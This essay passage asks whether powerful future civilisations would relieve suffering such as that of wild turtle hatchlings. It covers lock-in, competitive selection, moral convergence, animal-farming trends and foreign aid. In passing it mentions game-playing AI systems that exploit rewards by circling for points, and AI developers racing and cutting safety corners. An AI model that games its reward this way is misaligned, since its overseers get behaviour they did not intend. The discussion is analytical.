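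Civilisations can also coordinate well enough to survive without agreeing on how to use resources in space. States can agree not to destroy one another and still race to claim planets. Such agreements are also made among those with power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue from their claim about coordination that powerful agents will fare well, and they treat the welfare of powerless beings as a separate matter.

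The most detailed case for control is that technology might help people who already hold power to keep it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that rulers have always lost power because they die, their successors want other things, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans, and that advanced technology could remove each of these causes. Its main example is a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The power would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand the constitution and pursue its enforcement as a goal. It would then put the police and the army, by then mostly machines, under the AGI's control and store copies of the AGI in many places. If the AGI's successors seemed to be drifting, the power could reload the original to check them. The essay compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret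 the American constitution.

Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design a population that agrees with them, in which case they would hardly need surveillance. The essay uses Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of "lock-in", under which a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form before then and much less afterwards. Path-dependence is a broader term, meaning that the outcome could easily have been different had earlier events gone differently.

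A regime would not need all this technology at the start. If it could hold power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of failure keeps shrinking. With a 90 per cent chance of success at every stage, the regime has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten stages. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

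The first step assumes that somebody can align an AGI with a constitution and keep it aligned. Lock-in also doesn't imply control, because outcomes can become permanent without anyone intending them. Forethought considers star systems that are far easier to defend than to attack. If settlers claimed them on a "finders keepers" basis, whoever happened to be strongest at the time could keep them indefinitely, though perhaps nobody had planned that division.

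### The case that competition decides

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) argues against the premise that people with greater powers can choose how their society develops. He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another, all peaceful except one that wants to expand. It destroys one neighbour and absorbs another. A third flees, leaving its land to the aggressor. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by adopting the aggressor's organisation and weapons. In each case, the aggressor's way of life spreads. Because peace needs every tribe's agreement, a single tribe can force all the others to compete for power.

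Schmookler defines power as the capacity to get one's way against the will of another. Power in this sense is relative, so if every tribe doubles its strength, none gains power over the others. Growing capability therefore need not bring control. He also explains how selection can steer a society whose members mostly think about other things. When soot covered Britain, birds ate the pale moths and the species grew darker, though being dark never became the purpose of a moth's life. Similarly, people can care about music, family and justice while the societies that survive are those that fight and produce best.

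The rise of farming is a possible example. According to Assadi, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Within several thousand years nearly everyone farmed, and humanity could not have decided against it at any point. Schmookler cautions that many changes that made societies stronger also helped them reach other goals, so the trend towards strength does not by itself prove that selection caused it.

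Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* challenges the assumption that those who steer the future will still have today's aims. As Tomasik summarises it, agents optimised for competition could replace beings who value fun, leisure and relationships. Assadi describes how this might happen to digital minds, which would be easy to copy and modify. Competition might favour minds that enjoy their work more, or minds that are more afraid of doing it badly. Anyone who later stopped the competition and took charge would already be a product of it. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness because it does not help them to compete. This would end both their suffering and their happiness without anyone having decided to end either.

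Bostrom's remedy for the danger of undirected evolution is a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or a dominant AI. Tomasik reports that Bostrom thinks Earth-based life will more likely than not form one eventually. Bostrom can therefore take that danger seriously and still expect someone to end up in control.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) uses the term "value erosion" for a similar process that can begin while everyone's values are still intact. In a race to build advanced AI, a developer that takes time over safety falls behind, so all of them cut corners. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a formal model in which a high degree of competition makes such a race riskier. Dafoe extends the idea from safety to anything people value that makes them less competitive, and gives privacy and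 relative equality as possible present-day examples. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that when a rival has an advantageous practice, other groups either adopt the practice or lose resources to the rival.

Value erosion weakens the hope that falling costs will make kindness easy. Suppose that resting its sentient digital workers cuts a company's output by 5 per cent. That sounds affordable. But if customers always buy from the cheapest supplier, the 5 per cent may cost the company all its business. Every company in the industry might want the workers to have rest, and would vote for a law requiring it, and still not provide it alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that good values could lose out like this even after people have solved alignment. (Whether a race for space would really select against concern for suffering is the subject of a later section.)

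Tomasik doubts that even a singleton would be enough for humane values to shape the future. It must also not blindly optimise some pointless goal, it must keep its values stable while it modifies itself, and its designers must have cared about more than their own gain. He also cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a singleton might fear rivals from other planets and hurry to build stronger successors whose goals it could not fully check. Robin Hanson writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power dominating Earth would face alien competition in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever.

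Humane values may not have much control today, either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that economic and political systems often produce outcomes that don't match what individuals want and that favour the powerful. Extrapolating from this, one would expect humane values to remain weak. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that future agents will probably have better tools for settling disagreements.

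Distance makes it hard to govern from one place. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a question and its answer could take 200,000 years, and many settlers in other galaxies could never signal home at all. Lock-in partly solves this, because each ship can carry its own copy of the system that enforces the constitution. But the home government loses the ability to correct mistakes. If it learned in the year 10,000 that its test for suffering missed a class of animals, ships already far away might keep using the old test for a very long time.

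### What could keep competition in check

Assadi looks for conditions under which people could still choose their future and finds three. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate well enough to do the same by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

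P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

With invented probabilities of 50, 60 and 50 per cent, the formula gives a minimum of 15 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to steer. The formula also leaves out extinction and takeover by uncontrolled AI.

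Better technology might help with coordination. Reliable lie detectors could show that a leader means what she says, and rivals could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But technology can also help cheats. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to sabotage software for nuclear disarmament inspections in a way that experts reading the code would miss. The winning program could make a detector accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a state take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

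When defences are strong, each owner controls only its own resources. If 1,000 groups hold equal shares of the stars and 50 of them care about wild animals, about 5 per cent of the planets with animals get help. Those 50 groups cannot force the others to do more, though they could offer to trade.

The end of technological progress could strengthen either rulers or competition. Forethought expects it to make whoever rules more secure, since no new invention would upset their plans. Assadi thinks rapid change is one reason competition seems weak today, because practices that suit one level of technology have no time to spread before the next arrives. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which apparently makes them somewhat less competitive. Once technology stopped changing, there would be enough time for selection to spread the most competitive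 practices. The outcome probably depends on whether someone has already suppressed competition by then.

### Control magnifies whatever aims hold it

Greater control makes outcomes depend more on what the people or machines in charge want. That could be very good or very bad for anyone who suffers:

| | Indifferent to suffering | Committed to relieving it | Wants some suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
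| Little control | Suffering rises or falls as a by-product of competition | Scattered rescues by groups that can afford them | Scattered cruelty, which also uses up resources |
| Strong control | The side effects of one plan, repeated everywhere | Relief wherever ships arrive in time, and limits on new suffering | Cruelty on the largest scale, with nobody able to stop it |

In an invented example, a civilisation has 100 units of resources. Each unit that its rulers direct removes 10 units of suffering if the rulers are committed to relief, and adds 10 if their plans are harmful. Each unit that nobody directs adds 1. If the rulers direct 10 units, suffering falls by 10 under the good rulers and rises by 190 under the bad ones. If they direct 90 units, it falls by 890 or rises by 910.

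Whether more control is desirable therefore depends on who is likely to have it. In this example, more control lowers expected suffering only if the chance of good rulers is above 45 per cent, because above that level a directed unit of resources does less harm on average than an undirected one. The threshold would be lower if undirected competition caused more suffering than assumed here.

Indifferent rulers can be nearly as dangerous as cruel ones if their projects use beings that suffer. In an example from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, also with made-up numbers, colonising space has a value of −10 if good actors are in control and −100 if indifferent ones are, on a view focused on preventing bad things. Good actors who held that view could raise the value to zero by calling off the colonisation, but indifferent actors would have no reason to stop, so the value would stay at −100.

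New generations have often brought new moral views, but Forethought notes that people who can design their successors might entrench the norms of their own day. If they did so while hardly anyone cared about wild animals, they would remove the chance that later generations would care more. A society that left its norms open to change would keep that chance, but it could also become crueller.

The people who win control may also be unusual. Schmookler says that the people who shape history rise to power because they are good at seizing and using it, and that humanity would generally not choose them. Forethought thinks a global dictator is more likely than the average person to be sadistic or psychopathic, and to torture enemies for entertainment. This gives some reason to prefer a world government that states form by agreement to one that a conqueror imposes. But an agreement mainly serves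 the parties to it. A treaty could protect animals on distant planets only if at least one party cared enough about them to ask for this and give something up in return.

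## Whether capable civilisations would come to care about suffering

Intelligence alone does not guarantee that anyone with power will care about distant animals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An artificial mind could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming more intelligent would make it better at counting without changing its goal.

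Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and so could a civilisation that ignored all pain outside its own species.

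The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each one is. Bostrom thinks we can often predict what goals a mind will have. Competent designers will give a machine the goals they want, and a digital copy of a human brain may keep human motives. Evolved aliens would probably care about food, injury and their young, and members of a social species might be loyal to their group and resent freeloaders. A civilisation descended from social animals therefore probably starts out caring about somebody. The thesis means we can't infer that a civilisation is kind just because it is capable, but it gives no reason to expect capable civilisations to be callous.

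### What the appeal to moral truth requires

Some philosophers think that intelligence and morality are more closely linked than this. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies to two of their arguments. The first is that moral reasoning is a kind of reasoning, so a mind that is better than humans at every other kind should also be better at ethics, and should notice that some goals are not worth having. Peter Railton adds evidence from psychopaths, who have cognitive as well as moral deficits. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other.

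Dung answers that knowing what one ought to do is different from wanting to do it. A machine that wants only paperclips could write the best ethics papers in the world. It could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to change it, since a new goal would mean fewer paperclips. Tomasik likewise points out that many brilliant people know how much suffering meat causes and eat it anyway.

The second argument, from Olle Häggström, is meant to close this gap. It assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (motivational internalism). Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are), in which 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards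 internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Even all three assumptions together may not be enough. According to Dung, internalism is a claim about when we should describe someone as making a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and never feel any pull to follow it. Internalists can accept this, and would say only that she does not sincerely believe her own advice. Similarly, a civilisation could publish a flawless proof that the deaths on the turtles' planet are bad and do nothing to prevent them. Internalism would imply only that its members did not sincerely believe what they published.

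Dung also points to reinforcement learning, which engineers use today to train AI systems to get as much reward as they can. Engineers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have become very good at going round in circles to collect points without playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train very broad abilities on any reward. He also allows that goals might be independent of intelligence in machines but not in humans, who sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. The case against moral convergence is therefore stronger for a civilisation run by AI systems than for one run by evolved beings.

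Moral truth would also have to favour the relief of suffering. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) imagines people discovering moral facts that call for the creation of suffering, and thinks we might not feel compelled to obey them. Tomasik, quoted in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, says he would read a book of moral truth out of interest but would not feel obliged to follow it. By the same reasoning, a civilisation could ignore a moral truth that required it to relieve suffering.

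### How much agreement does relief need?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that most people with power are unlikely to come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird. They might learn it and remain unmoved or, if moral beliefs do motivate, avoid learning it, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If realism is false, nothing beyond their own starting points would lead people to agree. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People today have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement may likewise give way to large differences as they reflect more.

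But Forethought is asking about a very narrow target, a future with more than half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. Two people who wanted to maximise happiness could miss it because they disagreed about which experiences are best, or about which kind of brain produces them with the fewest resources. Relieving suffering requires much less agreement. Someone who values pleasure above all and someone who values knowledge above all can both think agony is bad, and Anthis lists the badness of suffering among the similarities between human value systems that might point to convergence. Forethought's pessimism therefore applies only partly to the turtles' planet, where disagreements are more likely to be about whose agony counts and how much anyone should give up to prevent it.

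Forethought questions the common expectation that, after reflection, humans would converge with one another but aliens and AI systems would not converge with humans. Shared human preferences are too weak to bring different people to exactly the same view, so convergence would need another cause, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or something in the nature of good experiences that leads whoever has them to believe they are good. These causes would also work on aliens. If that is right, reflection leads to the same values either in a wide range of civilisations or in hardly any. Concern about suffering may fall in between, because species that evolved to feel pain would have something in common that a paperclip-maximising AI lacks.

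Bostrom has more recently suggested that the preferences of advanced civilisations might themselves form norms that humans and their AI systems should follow. *what can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this idea depends on assumptions about how similarly such minds would think, and that those assumptions need better support. Also, such norms would cover the hatchlings only if some of these civilisations already cared about them.

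### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed aims

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a more modest case for optimism, which needs future aims to overlap with ours but not to match them fully. They compare what future agents will want for the world beyond themselves with what we would want after careful reflection. These aims could be parallel, with future agents valuing what we would value; orthogonal, with each side indifferent to what the other cares about; or opposed, with future agents valuing what we see as harmful.

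Brauner and Grosse-Holz think aims opposed to ours are the least likely, because the range of possible aims is vast and few are the exact reverse of ours. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would not also aim to prevent flourishing life, just as we don't aim to prevent paperclips. Similarly, if we would want some class of beings to be free after reflection, future agents might well not care about those beings, but it would be odd if they specifically wanted them to be unfree.

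We can use geometry to estimate roughly how strong this argument is. Suppose we describe an agent's aims as a list of weights, positive or negative, on N different features of the world, and treat the list as an arrow in N dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if the aims are parallel, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposed. If both arrows point in random directions, the cosine is typically about 1/√N from zero. With 10,000 features that is 0.01, so two unrelated sets of aims will almost certainly be close to orthogonal. By the same calculation, parallel aims are just as improbable as opposed ones, but shared ancestry or reflection might make aims parallel. Hatred and revenge can also produce opposed aims, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that people wish others well much more often than they wish them harm. They note that societies have rules against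 hurting at least some others, but none against helping them.

Forethought gives four reasons to expect that future agents will reflect better than we can. First, they will probably be more intelligent and rational. Second, they will know more, and might have machines that let them feel what another creature feels. These machines might matter most for the hatchlings, since someone who had felt what it is like to dry out on a beach could hardly keep seeing it as scenery. Third, philosophy will have advanced. Fourth, future agents will have more time and resources for thinking. Forethought expects that each person could run billions of simulated deliberations, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

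Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume here that future agents care about moral reflection, but acknowledge that some may not. Forethought doubts that most people would want to act on the conclusions they reached through reflection. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after endless reflection she would spend the money on strangers, but she will still buy the present. If people do not reflect, their values may drift at random, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect to lead to orthogonal aims.

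Agents with orthogonal aims can still do enormous damage through side effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge, for example, that factory farming harms animals more than it benefits people. In an invented example, a civilisation has 100 units of resources. Agents with parallel aims control 30 units and remove one unit of suffering with each. Agents with opposed aims control one unit and use it to create 10 units of suffering. Agents with orthogonal aims control the other 69, and each unit they spend adds half a unit of suffering as a side effect. In total, 30 units of suffering are removed and 44.5 are added, and more than three quarters of the added suffering comes from the agents with orthogonal aims, who intend no harm.

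The result depends heavily on the size of the side effect. At a quarter of a unit, total suffering falls slightly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even slight concern for sentient "tools", such as digital workers, could make a large difference, because designers who felt it would probably prefer to give them good lives. They also expect some agents to create minds purely so that those minds can be happy, and think that this could outweigh the side effects, though such happiness counts for much less on a suffering-focused view.

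### Why reflective survivors might accept suffering

People with suffering-focused views have another reply, which grants that future agents will reflect better than we do. A species whose members all concluded that life was not worth the suffering would leave few descendants, and so would a culture that discouraged having children. Civilisations that survive long enough to settle space are therefore likely to start reflecting already convinced that existence is good and that more of it is better. Careful thought might make this conviction more consistent without weakening it. Such a civilisation could sincerely want to help the turtles and protect their breeding grounds, with the result that more hatchlings are born and more die.

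Critics also distinguish the weak conclusion that future agents will make better moral decisions than we would, because they will know more, from the strong conclusion that the future will be good. Well-informed agents can know exactly how much suffering a plan involves and still go ahead with it. On a symmetric view, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, they sometimes should. For example, a world of 1 billion superb lives worth 100 units each has a total of 100 billion units. A world of 10 billion terrible lives at −100 each and 2 trillion lives barely worth living at 1 each has a total of 1,000 billion, so it is better on this view. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Many people reject it, but someone can accept it without making a factual mistake.

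The point about survival does not show that the pro-life conviction is false. Future agents could learn about the bias and correct for it, and the opposite intuition, that no amount of happiness makes up for torture, may partly reflect our inability to imagine trillions of happy lives. But the point holds as a prediction about what survivors will want, whichever view is correct. How much it matters depends on the reader, because Brauner and Grosse-Holz measure future aims against the aims each of us would hold after reflection. They concede that people who expect their own reflected aims to be unusual will find the argument less convincing. This is likely to include people with strongly suffering-focused views.

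### Caring, paying and caring about strangers

An agent can care about suffering without caring enough to prevent it. If w is again the most an agent would give up to prevent some suffering, and c is the resources needed to prevent it, then an agent with w above zero cares to some degree, but it cares enough only if w is also above c. An agent may also have a high w for its own kind and a w of zero for everyone else, so a civilisation that spent half its income on its own sick might still spend nothing on hatchlings.

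People who care only slightly about suffering could give large sums to relieve it as they grow richer. Forethought sets out an argument that the satisfaction people get from extra spending falls faster when they spend on themselves than when they spend on doing good. Suppose a woman gets 10 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on herself, and 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit of money she spends on relieving suffering. The next unit of money she spends on herself adds about 10/x, which falls below 1 once x passes 10. She therefore keeps 10 and gives away the rest. With the same values, she gives away half of an income of 20 and 99 per cent of an income of 1,000.

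The argument implies that people will eventually spend most of their money on satisfying whichever taste fades most slowly, which need not be kindness. Forethought mentions people who might want ever more shrines to themselves, ever more galaxies as collector's items, or a larger art installation than their rival's. If the woman also got 1.1 units from every unit she spent on shrines, she would spend nothing on relief at any income. Even billionaires currently give away only about 6 per cent of Forethought's estimate of their income.

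Wealth does even less to extend concern to strangers. Members of a species often gain by looking after one another, and cooperation can spread to other groups that have something to offer. Beings that can't bargain or complain depend entirely on the concern of others. Anthis points out that the future may contain very many small, strange minds without political power, and that they may have no resources to bargain with, particularly if other agents created them and have always controlled them. Forethought notes that designers could also make digital minds that never object to how others treat them.

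### Buying relief from those who do not care

Most people might not have to care about suffering if the few who do could trade with the rest. Forethought considers this the most realistic route to a very good future. It calls such exchanges moral trade, and one of its examples is buying a caged bird to set it free. People with different aims can often each get nearly everything they want. For example, if one group wanted ordinary comfortable lives in the Milky Way and another wanted to use distant galaxies for some grand moral purpose, the first could take one galaxy and the second the other 20 billion or so.

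Forethought applies the idea to digital minds. In an invented example, an indifferent majority owns 990 units of wealth and a caring minority owns 10. The majority employs sentient digital workers who suffer, and treating them all decently would cost it 0.5 per cent of its wealth, or 4.95 units. The minority can offer 5 units in return for decent treatment, which gives the majority a small profit and makes all the workers better off. If decent treatment cost 5 per cent, or 49.5 units, the minority could help only about a fifth of the workers by paying everything it owns. Such deals therefore depend on decent treatment costing the indifferent majority little.

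Several other conditions have to hold as well:

1. Some of the people with power must care about the victims. Forethought has in mind anything from a minority down to about one person in a million, weighted by power. If a handful of rulers hold all the power, there may be no such person among them.
2. The groups must want different things from the same resources. If both want to use every last star for their own purpose, neither gains much by trading.
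3. The parties must be able to rely on each other's promises. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break.
4. No rule may forbid the deal. Forethought mentions the risk that a majority bans something that only a minority values. A majority that wanted nature left alone could ban the redesign of animals, and then no offer would be high enough.
5. Nobody must be able to profit from threats.

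The condition about threats may be the hardest to meet. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. The concern that made trade possible also exposes Bob to such threats. Refusing to give in may discourage later threats, but some people may carry out a threat to show that they are serious. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats, if not prevented, could make the future worse than nothing.

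Threats carried out with a fairly small share of resources could cancel the good done with the rest. MacAskill estimates in draft work that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. If a unit of resources produces equal amounts of either, the share needed to cancel the good is one fifth at a weight of 4 and one eleventh at a weight of 10. On strongly suffering-focused views, the tolerable share is close to zero, and people who hold such views may have more to gain from preventing threats than from using resources to relieve suffering.

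### Reverence for nature and the duty to rescue

Suppose the civilisation that reaches the turtles' planet hates cruelty but reveres wild nature. It has outlawed torture and spends whatever is needed to treat its digital workers well, so it cares enough about suffering to use resources on reducing it, even in beings unlike its own members. But nobody is being cruel to the hatchlings. The civilisation's members see the hatchlings' deaths as part of something outsiders have no right to alter, so they would give up resources to prevent a rescue. Machines that let them feel what a hatchling feels might persuade some of them to support one, but others might regard the pain as part of what they revere.

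Brauner and Grosse-Holz classify the aims in a similar dispute as orthogonal. Conservationists do not want animals to suffer, and people who want to relieve wild-animal suffering have nothing against ecosystems as such. There should therefore be room for a deal, such as Pearce's plan to reprogram the animals. But Forethought argues that two people who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who cares mainly about the environment, because no act of worship serves both gods. Whether the turtles' rescuers face the same difficulty depends on what the conservationists value. If they value forests, herds and species, a redesigned planet can still have all of these. If they value nature because nobody has interfered with it, any redesign destroys what they care about, and the two sides can at most divide the planets between them.

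A second civilisation might hold that it must never cause harm but has no duty to rescue anyone. Human law is often similar, punishing people who injure strangers far more readily than people who fail to help them. Such a civilisation would add little new suffering, since it would not create digital minds that suffer or stock barren planets with wildlife, but it would not help the hatchlings either. Anthis shows that people can judge such omissions differently. They may take wild-animal suffering as evidence that humans mean well, because humans did not intend it, or as evidence that they do not, because humans could do something about it and choose not to.

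A strict rule against harm could leave the turtles worse off than indifference would, because it would stop the civilisation from dismantling the planet for its metals, which would at least end the suffering there. The rule could also forbid rescues that starve predators, such as limiting the number of eggs. But the civilisation would not otherwise object to rescues. Any members who cared about the hatchlings could go and help them with their own resources, without winning a vote or compensating anybody, provided they also fed the predators.

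## What human history shows about wealth, power and suffering

Humanity is the only civilisation whose behaviour anyone can check, and it has become much more capable in a short time. People now use about thirty times as much energy as they did in 1800. If growing capability leads a civilisation to relieve more suffering, what people did with the extra power should show some sign of it.

### Children, patients and slaves

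Around 1800, roughly 40% of children died before the age of five, compared with about 4% today. The older figure is rough because it comes from parish registers and similar records in a handful of countries, but no plausible error could explain a tenfold fall. The number of deaths has also fallen, from more than 12 million in 1990 to fewer than 5 million a year recently. Parents in 1800 wanted their children to live just as parents do now, but they had no antibiotics, few vaccines and often no clean water. This is about as close as history comes to a case where people lacked only the capability to prevent suffering, though progress also required people to pay for sewers and for vaccinating other people's children.

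Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and anaesthesia soon became common in Europe and North America. It also helped surgeons, because a patient who lies still is easier to operate on. Yet as late as the 1980s, surgeons in rich countries operated on some newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns barely felt pain. Practice changed after parents protested and trials showed that babies recovered better with proper anaesthesia. Many farmers still castrate piglets without pain relief. The drugs existed in all these cases, but piglets depend on campaigners to object for them, whereas adults can refuse an operation and parents can complain on a baby's behalf.

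Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1800. Britain abolished it in most of its colonies by an Act of 1833, the United States followed in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, and Mauritania was the last country to abolish it, in 1981. Forced labour continued after these laws changed, and millions of people still work under compulsion. Growing wealth may have made abolition easier, as West argues, but Britain still paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of what its government spent in a year. Slaves also made slavery harder to maintain by winning a war of independence in Haiti by 1804 and rising in large numbers in Jamaica in 1831.

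Capability had helped to create the problem. Once Europeans had ships that could cross the Atlantic reliably, slave traders put about 12.5 million Africans aboard them, and the British Act came about three centuries after the trade began. People who hope that civilisations with starships will use them to relieve suffering have to account for this history.

Happiness has improved less clearly than life expectancy. Anthis cites the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their happiness since 1972 and found little change apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. People may judge their happiness against rising expectations, so their lives could have improved even though their answers have barely changed. Still, these results are a reason not to treat wealth as a direct measure of how much suffering has been relieved.

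### The growth of animal farming

While human lives grew longer, people bred far more animals for food. According to *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025), the average person ate about 23 kg of meat in 1961 and 43 kg in 2021. The population rose from about 3 billion to nearly 8 billion over the same period, so total meat consumption grew almost fivefold.

The number of animals matters more than the weight of meat, because one cow provides as much meat as many chickens. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2023 at over 85.4 billion, more than ten for every person alive. That was 1.79 per cent more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.88 per cent. At that rate the number would double in about 39 years. Chickens and ducks account for most of the growth. The figures are based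 on what governments report to the United Nations, and they are too low in at least one respect, because they leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

Estimates for fish are much less certain, because the industry reports tonnes rather than individuals. Fishcount estimates that the number of farmed fish killed each year grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019, to 124 billion. For 2022, it estimates 133 billion farmed fish (range 86 to 181 billion) and 630 billion farmed crustaceans, such as shrimps (range 310 to 950 billion). These figures exclude animals that die during rearing.

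These numbers don't measure suffering directly, since they would rise even if every animal lived well, but most of the animals probably don't live well. Green Queen, a trade publication on food, reports an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals are on factory farms. Economists have tried to rate the animals' lives on a scale from −10 to 10, with a negative score meaning that the animal would be better off unborn. They gave beef cattle a positive score and pigs a negative one, while other writers think that most farmed animals would be better off unborn. On a strongly suffering-focused view, the spread of farming may be a loss even where the score is positive.

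### Do animals fare better once countries are rich enough?

The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in 1955 that inequality first rises and then falls as an economy grows, a pattern now called a Kuznets curve. Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, proposed that harm to animals might follow the same path. Poor people can't afford much meat. As they grow richer they buy more, and when they are richer still they might start to pay for better treatment of animals, or for research into substitutes. Frank looked at farming, laboratories, pets and fur, and found that some measures of harm had passed a peak while others showed no sign of one.

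The hypothesis matters here because a civilisation that was far richer than any country today should be well past the peak, if there is one. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* tests for one in food, with data from 79 countries between 1991 and 2018. It models the protein that people get from meat as

protein = a + by − cy²,

where y is income per person and a, b and c are numbers to estimate from the data. If b and c are both positive, consumption peaks at y = b/2c. The estimated peak is at about $43,000, and for all animal protein at about $42,000. More than nine tenths of the observations lie below these levels, so most countries still have a long way to go before growth alone would reduce their consumption.

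We can't learn much from the formula about a civilisation with a thousand times our income. A curve of this shape must fall as fast as it rose, whatever people do. The published estimates imply that a typical country would eat no meat at an income of roughly $100,000 and a negative amount above that. Even a real decline would not have to come from sympathy for animals. The paper lists that as one of several possible causes, along with worries about health and the environment, new substitutes and fashions in diet.

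The number of farmed animals can also keep rising after protein consumption peaks. Olsson and Alexandrie (2019), in *A Beef with Growth?*, counted the years that animals spend on farms to supply one person's food for a year. For an average American, they cite estimates of 3.3 years for chickens raised for meat and only 0.1 for beef cattle. Someone who replaces beef with chicken may therefore eat less meat but cause more animals to live on farms. Their data cover 155 countries from 1992 to 2013. Any peak in animal years came at an income between about $67,000 and $116,000, which at least 98 per cent of countries had not reached.

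Olsson and Alexandrie doubt that there is a peak. A curve that keeps rising but flattens out fitted their data better. On that curve, doubling income is associated with roughly 80 to 150 more days of farmed-animal life per person per year. (The thesis gives 112 to 216 days for a 1 per cent rise, but its coefficients imply those figures for a rise by a factor of about 2.7.) The study follows the same countries over time, so lasting differences between them, such as religion, should not distort the result. It cannot rule out other causes that changed along with income, and it leaves out fish.

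The evidence is a little more encouraging for species that people keep as pets. Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* summarises a comparison of rich countries in which experiments on animals rose with income, but experiments on cats and dogs began to level off in the richest. The more equal of these countries also ate less meat and had stricter rules protecting animals, though equality was not linked to stricter rules among American states. Equality might make people more considerate, or some other feature of these societies might explain both their equality and their treatment of animals.

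### What rich countries give to strangers

Foreign aid is a rough measure of what people will pay to help strangers who can offer little in return. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of their combined national income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden passed the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent. Military spending worldwide was about $2.9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026).

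Donor countries gave a larger share of their national income as aid when they were poorer. The Center for Global Development's *Why is the World So Stingy?* (2020) puts the share at 0.51 per cent in 1960, when the median donor country had an income per person of about $10,000. By 2020 the median was about $43,000 and the share had fallen to 0.31 per cent. Over the same period, donors went from being 10 times as rich as the countries that depended most on aid to 24 times as rich. Most of the fall in the share came in the 1960s. Development Initiatives' *Investments to End Poverty 2018* (2018) shows that the share was 0.33 per cent in 1970 and 0.31 per cent in 2017, and that this small drop came from newer donors, who gave less.

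Aid still grew in absolute terms. Development Initiatives calculates that it quadrupled between 1960 and 2017, while donors' income rose more than sixfold. If aid A depends on income Y as A ∝ Yᵏ, then k is at most ln 4/ln 6, or about 0.77. If that pattern held, a civilisation a million times richer than today's donors would give roughly 40,000 times as much aid, but only about 0.01 per cent of its income. This is only an illustration, but it counts against the idea that richer people will satisfy their own wants and then give away a growing share, since donors' wants kept pace with their incomes.

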